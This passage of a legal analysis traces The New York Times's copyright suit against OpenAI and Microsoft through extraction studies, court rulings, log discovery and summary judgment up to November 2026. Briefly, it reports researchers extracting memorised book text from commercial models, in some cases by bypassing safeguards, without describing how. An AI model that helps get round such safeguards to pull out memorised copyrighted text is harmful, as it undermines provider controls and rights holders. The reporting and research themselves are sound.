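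The average for Exhibit J is probably too low, though. Freeman and colleagues left out refusals and any responses that OpenAI's filter blocked. That removed 69% of the Exhibit J responses, but only 4% of those for the other older articles and none for the control set. The filter stops long word-for-word matches, so the researchers may have excluded the articles that GPT-4 had memorised best. They also ran their tests at least six months after the Times sued, by which time OpenAI could have strengthened its defences, so their results describe the 2024 product better than the one the Times had tested.

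Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on books in August and September 2025. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Company | Share of the book extracted | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% | No |
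| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 reproduced part of the first chapter after 5,179 attempts, then refused to continue. The researchers mostly chose books that they expected models to have memorized, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Still, two of the models recited text without being tricked, so recitation did not always require an attack. The small amount recovered from OpenAI's model may be due to its safeguards as much as to a lack of memorized text.

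Experts in the lawsuit have since run larger tests on news articles. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the company's account of the results. OpenAI's expert chose 710 of the publishers' works at random, collected more than 68,000 responses to prompts about them, and found no regurgitation. When he tried to force it, using 19 works and more than 9,400 prompts, ChatGPT produced 2.3% of the works' text on average. Experts for the Times and two other publishers used over 250 million prompts, some on models OpenAI had never released. According to OpenAI, they got partial matches for fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each.

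Those are small shares, and searches of real conversations have found even less. These findings make it hard to argue that people were using ChatGPT to read Times articles it had memorized. But they do not cover retrieval, and even a small percentage of a large archive could lead to heavy statutory damages.

### Were the prompts improper?

OpenAI's terms forbade extracting data, and the Times seems to have done that. The charge that the Times also broke the terms' ban on infringing others' rights is harder to sustain, because the Times owned the articles and OpenAI itself told the court that the owner had authorized these copies.

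The newspaper also had a reasonable excuse, since testing GPT-4 was one of the few ways to find out what was in it. Breaking a company's terms may have consequences under contract law, but GPT-4 still reproduced the text.

OpenAI's objection that the Times had refused to share its examples was fairer. Ahmed and colleagues shared their findings with the four companies and gave them 90 days to respond before publishing. A newspaper preparing a lawsuit has less reason to be so open, but the Times could have published its settings and the number of articles it tried after it sued.

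## What the court and the evidence have made of the claims since

Judge Stein ruled on the motions to dismiss on 4 April 2025, more than a year after the companies filed them. His opinion for the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), also covered two later lawsuits against the same companies. The New York Daily News and seven other regional newspapers filed one, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, filed the other. That month a judicial panel merged about a dozen cases against OpenAI for pretrial proceedings, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

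### The April 2025 opinion

OpenAI had argued that the Times sued too late over the datasets for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It pointed to public documents from 2019 and 2020, and to a November 2020 article in which a Times reporter, Cade Metz, wrote that OpenAI had trained its models on nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Judge Stein held that such a general report did not put the Times on notice that OpenAI had copied its articles. He wrote that copyright owners have no general duty to police the internet, and that the law does not hold a sophisticated publisher to a higher standard. He left OpenAI free to make the argument again with evidence of what the newspaper knew in 2020.

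Exhibit J helped the Times on the claim that the companies contributed to infringement by users. The companies had objected that the Times had produced the only examples itself, relying on a 1998 case in which the legal publisher West could name no infringer except its own lawyers. Judge Stein thought that more than a hundred pages of recited articles, together with press reports of users getting copyrighted text out of the chatbots, made infringement by ordinary users plausible. He also held that a company in his circuit can be liable if it had reason to know of the infringement, and the Times had warned both companies directly.

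The companies also invoked the 1984 Sony video recorder case. Judge Stein found it different because Sony had no further contact with customers after selling them a machine, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft have a continuing relationship with their users, and because the recorder was not built from copied films. He found a closer parallel in a 1911 case, in which the Supreme Court held the producer of an unauthorized *Ben-Hur* film liable because the producer had supplied the copied work itself.

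Exhibit J weakened the Times's claims about copyright management information. The outputs lacked bylines and notices, but Judge Stein held that this did not show OpenAI had removed them from its training data, because an excerpt can omit details that remain in the full article. The other publishers kept their removal claims against OpenAI because they had named the software involved, alleging that OpenAI built WebText with Dragnet and Newspaper, two programs that extract the main text of a web page without the copyright notice. A related claim alleged that the companies had distributed copies knowing that this information had been removed. It failed because the law requires a nearly complete copy, and nearly every output in Exhibit J stops in the middle of a sentence.

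Judge Stein dismissed the Times's claims about this information without prejudice, so the newspaper could plead them again. In June 2026, The New York Times (2026) submitted a draft complaint to the court that limits this claim to OpenAI, and only for removing the information.

The judge dismissed the misappropriation claim for good because it did not fit the "hot news" exception. The complaint did not show that the companies had passed the Times's reporting off as their own. The prompts in the body of the complaint asked for particular articles, usually by title, and those in Exhibit J quoted from the articles, so the user already had reason to know whose work it was. The Times did not allege that the outputs in Exhibit J had appeared while the stories were still news. The chatbots also credited Wirecutter by name, and its product reviews were not breaking news.

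Judge Stein accepted that the companies might well be benefiting from Wirecutter's testing and harming the Times. But he held that copyright law governs that claim, so the Times can now recover lost commissions only to the extent that a chatbot copied Wirecutter's wording.

Claims over summaries of news stories face the same difficulty. In the same opinion, Judge Stein threw out the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim that bullet-point summaries of its articles infringed copyright. Six months later, Bloomberg Law reported, he let authors sue over ChatGPT's outputs, relying on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels. The different results make sense because a summary of a novel takes characters and plot that the author invented, while a summary of a news story takes mainly facts.

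### Cox v. Sony and the failed amendment

The claim about users survived in 2025 on the theory that the companies had "materially contributed" to infringement they had reason to know about. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that theory in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over customers who shared pirated music. The Court held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended the service to be used that way. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that intent can be proved by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

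ChatGPT fits neither well, since people use it for many lawful purposes and OpenAI tries to block recited text. OpenAI asked Judge Stein to end the claim, and the Times gave it up in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on 25 June. The newspaper also dropped its trademark dilution claim "in the interest of judicial economy". None of its remaining claims depends on the headlines and recommendations the chatbots invented.

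To save its separate claim that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by OpenAI, the Times proposed to allege that Microsoft had induced the infringement and had supplied services tailored to it, including a supercomputer with no other significant use. Redactions hide most of the supporting evidence. The allegation about the supercomputer is hard to believe, since a machine that can train a model on Times articles can also train one on licensed text. The Times argued that it had acted within three months of the Supreme Court's decision and needed no new evidence.

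On 6 August, Judge Stein denied the newspapers leave to add a new contributory infringement claim. He wrote that they had "not demonstrated good cause" for amending "at this late stage", in an order quoted by MLex (2026). He also dismissed with prejudice their claims of material contribution to users' infringement and the dilution claims, according to the passages reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

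That wording does not cover the original claim against Microsoft, which concerns infringement by OpenAI. But the original claim also relies on material contribution, and without the amendment little supports it. The practical loss may be small, because Microsoft still faces the claims of direct and vicarious infringement.

### What users' conversations showed

Measuring how often regurgitation happens, which OpenAI says is rare, took a long fight over ChatGPT's logs, the stored records of what users asked and what the chatbot answered. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs, according to her later order in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times had asked the court to preserve even chats that users had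 deleted, and first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI says the newspaper thought it might find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall.

Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected on 10 December that the conversations were private. Judge Stein upheld her order in early January, finding that she had given users' privacy enough weight, according to a Bloomberg Law report excerpted by Currier (2026) in *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*. OpenAI masked personal information in the logs and restricted what the Times could copy or print.

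OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. If so, the two sides largely agree that verbatim reproductions are rare. But OpenAI also says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one conversation, the same rate would produce about 1,200 verbatim reproductions a week.

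The figure reflects OpenAI's filter against regurgitation as well as the model, because it counts only text that reached users. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million logs from before it installed the filter. Those logs are a better guide to how often the models recited text when nothing blocked it.

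Much less has come out about how the Times made Exhibit J. On 3 March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Wang to let it question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit and to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The Times's records could show whether OpenAI's figure of tens of thousands of attempts is accurate, how many articles the newspaper tried, and how it chose the hundred it printed.

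### The accusations of deleted evidence

In July 2026 the news publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets and of deleting other key evidence (Copyhype, 2026). If OpenAI could search the datasets all along, it could have told the Times much sooner which articles they contained. In serious cases, a judge can tell jurors to assume that destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it, so the motion could affect a trial as well as cost OpenAI money. Judge Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March.

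OpenAI's public chronology of the lawsuit, whose latest entry is dated 30 October 2026, leaves out the July motion but answers a different accusation, from November 2024, that OpenAI had destroyed data. OpenAI says the Times asked for a change to a computer it was using to inspect data, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times was wrongly keeping its searches. By this account, the Times only had to run the searches again. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how Times staff used OpenAI's models. Even if both statements are right, they do not explain what OpenAI told the court about searching its datasets.

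### The summary judgment motions

OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each moved for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* says the two sides' records "barely overlap". OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in its chat logs, and the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The publishers sensibly asked for judgment on training only, where the scale of the copying is their best fact, and left out copied answers, whose rarity is the best fact for OpenAI.

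MLex's *OpenAI says news publishers can't own facts in US copyright case* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument, made in its brief, that it used the articles to learn from and that publishers cannot claim exclusive rights over the facts in them. Microsoft says that the same kind of training is fair use for the model behind Copilot, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers' answer in October that the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely. Both descriptions are partly true. OpenAI copied whole articles, including both their facts and their wording, and its defence depends on what it then did with them.

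OpenAI also defends how it gathered the text. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI says it used data that Common Crawl collected under its policy on websites' crawling instructions, did not bypass paywalls, and filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist. The Times ranks high in OpenAI's own list of WebText sources, which suggests that any such blocklist came later or did not apply to every dataset.

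#### Bartz and Kadrey

Both sides are arguing over two June 2025 decisions by federal judges in California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was highly transformative and a fair use, though he did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of market harm. He added that in many other cases, training without permission would be unlawful.

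OpenAI relies on both decisions. The Times disputes that the use of its articles was transformative and says the California plaintiffs never showed that AI outputs competed with their books, according to Axios. It also wants Judge Stein to follow the precedents that bind a New York court, which do not include the California decisions.

The Times has a fair point about the evidence. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot had given anyone infringing copies of their books, whereas the Times has alleged from the start that the defendants' chatbots gave users infringing copies of its articles. But *Kadrey* may help the newspaper more, even though the plaintiffs in that case lost. Judge Chhabria suggested that a flood of machine-written text could harm the market for human writing even if none of it copied a particular work. Lawyers call this market dilution. Rijo reported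 that several outside briefs in the Times case attack the idea. OpenAI has reason to want it rejected, because finding only 24 verbatim reproductions would not refute it.

Market dilution is harder to argue for news than for novels. A reader who gets the facts of a story from ChatGPT may well skip the article, but rival newspapers have always been free to report the same facts. The Times needs to show harm from copying its expression, or persuade Judge Stein to count a broader kind of harm.

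OpenAI also has to deal with a federal appeals court ruling about ROSS Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to develop a competing research service. OpenAI argues that its own training was different.

#### Does harm from retrieval count against training?

OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing training with web browsing. The two are different, which weakens any claim that training alone draws readers away from current news coverage. But ChatGPT needs a trained model to turn fetched pages into an answer, so the publishers can reasonably say that training helped create the competing product. The market-harm question may depend on how far Judge Stein separates the two. OpenAI cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the Times's work, and Microsoft makes similar claims for Copilot, Axios reported.

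OpenAI says that in October the plaintiffs withdrew one study supporting their side, after the court granted a motion in which OpenAI complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it.

The US government (2026) supported OpenAI on training in a brief, warning that misunderstanding fair use would hold back science and prosperity and citing as an example an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. It urged the court to assess each use separately, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Under that approach, copying text to train a model would not infringe unless some distinct use replaced the protected expression. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, similarly argued that training was likely fair use but reproducing fetched pages likely was not.

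If Judge Stein draws the line in the same place, the Times could still win over articles that ChatGPT or Copilot fetched and copied, but it would lose the claim that covers by far the most works.

#### How many works?

The Times now says it owns more than 10 million registered works, up from 3 million in its first complaint. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 each, damages for all of them would exceed $1.5 trillion. OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' articles and denies that statutory damages should be calculated per article.

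For statutory damages, copyright law treats a compilation as one work. The Times publishes about 250 articles a day, so if a court treated each day's output as a single compilation, 10 million articles would become roughly 40,000 works, and the maximum award would fall to $6 billion.

### Where the seven counts stand

Judge Stein had not ruled on any of the summary judgment motions by early November 2026.

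| Count | What happened | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct infringement | Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's time-limit argument in April 2025 | Awaiting summary judgment |
| 2. Vicarious infringement | The companies did not challenge it in their 2024 motions | Still in the case |
| 3. Contributory infringement by Microsoft, for helping OpenAI | Judge Stein refused in August 2026 to let the Times rewrite it to fit *Cox* | Not expressly dismissed, but its legal theory has gone |
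| 4. Contributory infringement, for helping users | It survived in April 2025; the Times dropped it after *Cox* | Dismissed with prejudice |
| 5. Removal of copyright management information | Judge Stein dismissed it in April 2025 without prejudice; the Times pleaded it again | Live against OpenAI only |
| 6. Misappropriation | Judge Stein held in April 2025 that federal copyright law overrides it | Dismissed with prejudice |
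| 7. Trademark dilution | The Times dropped it in June 2026 | Dismissed with prejudice |
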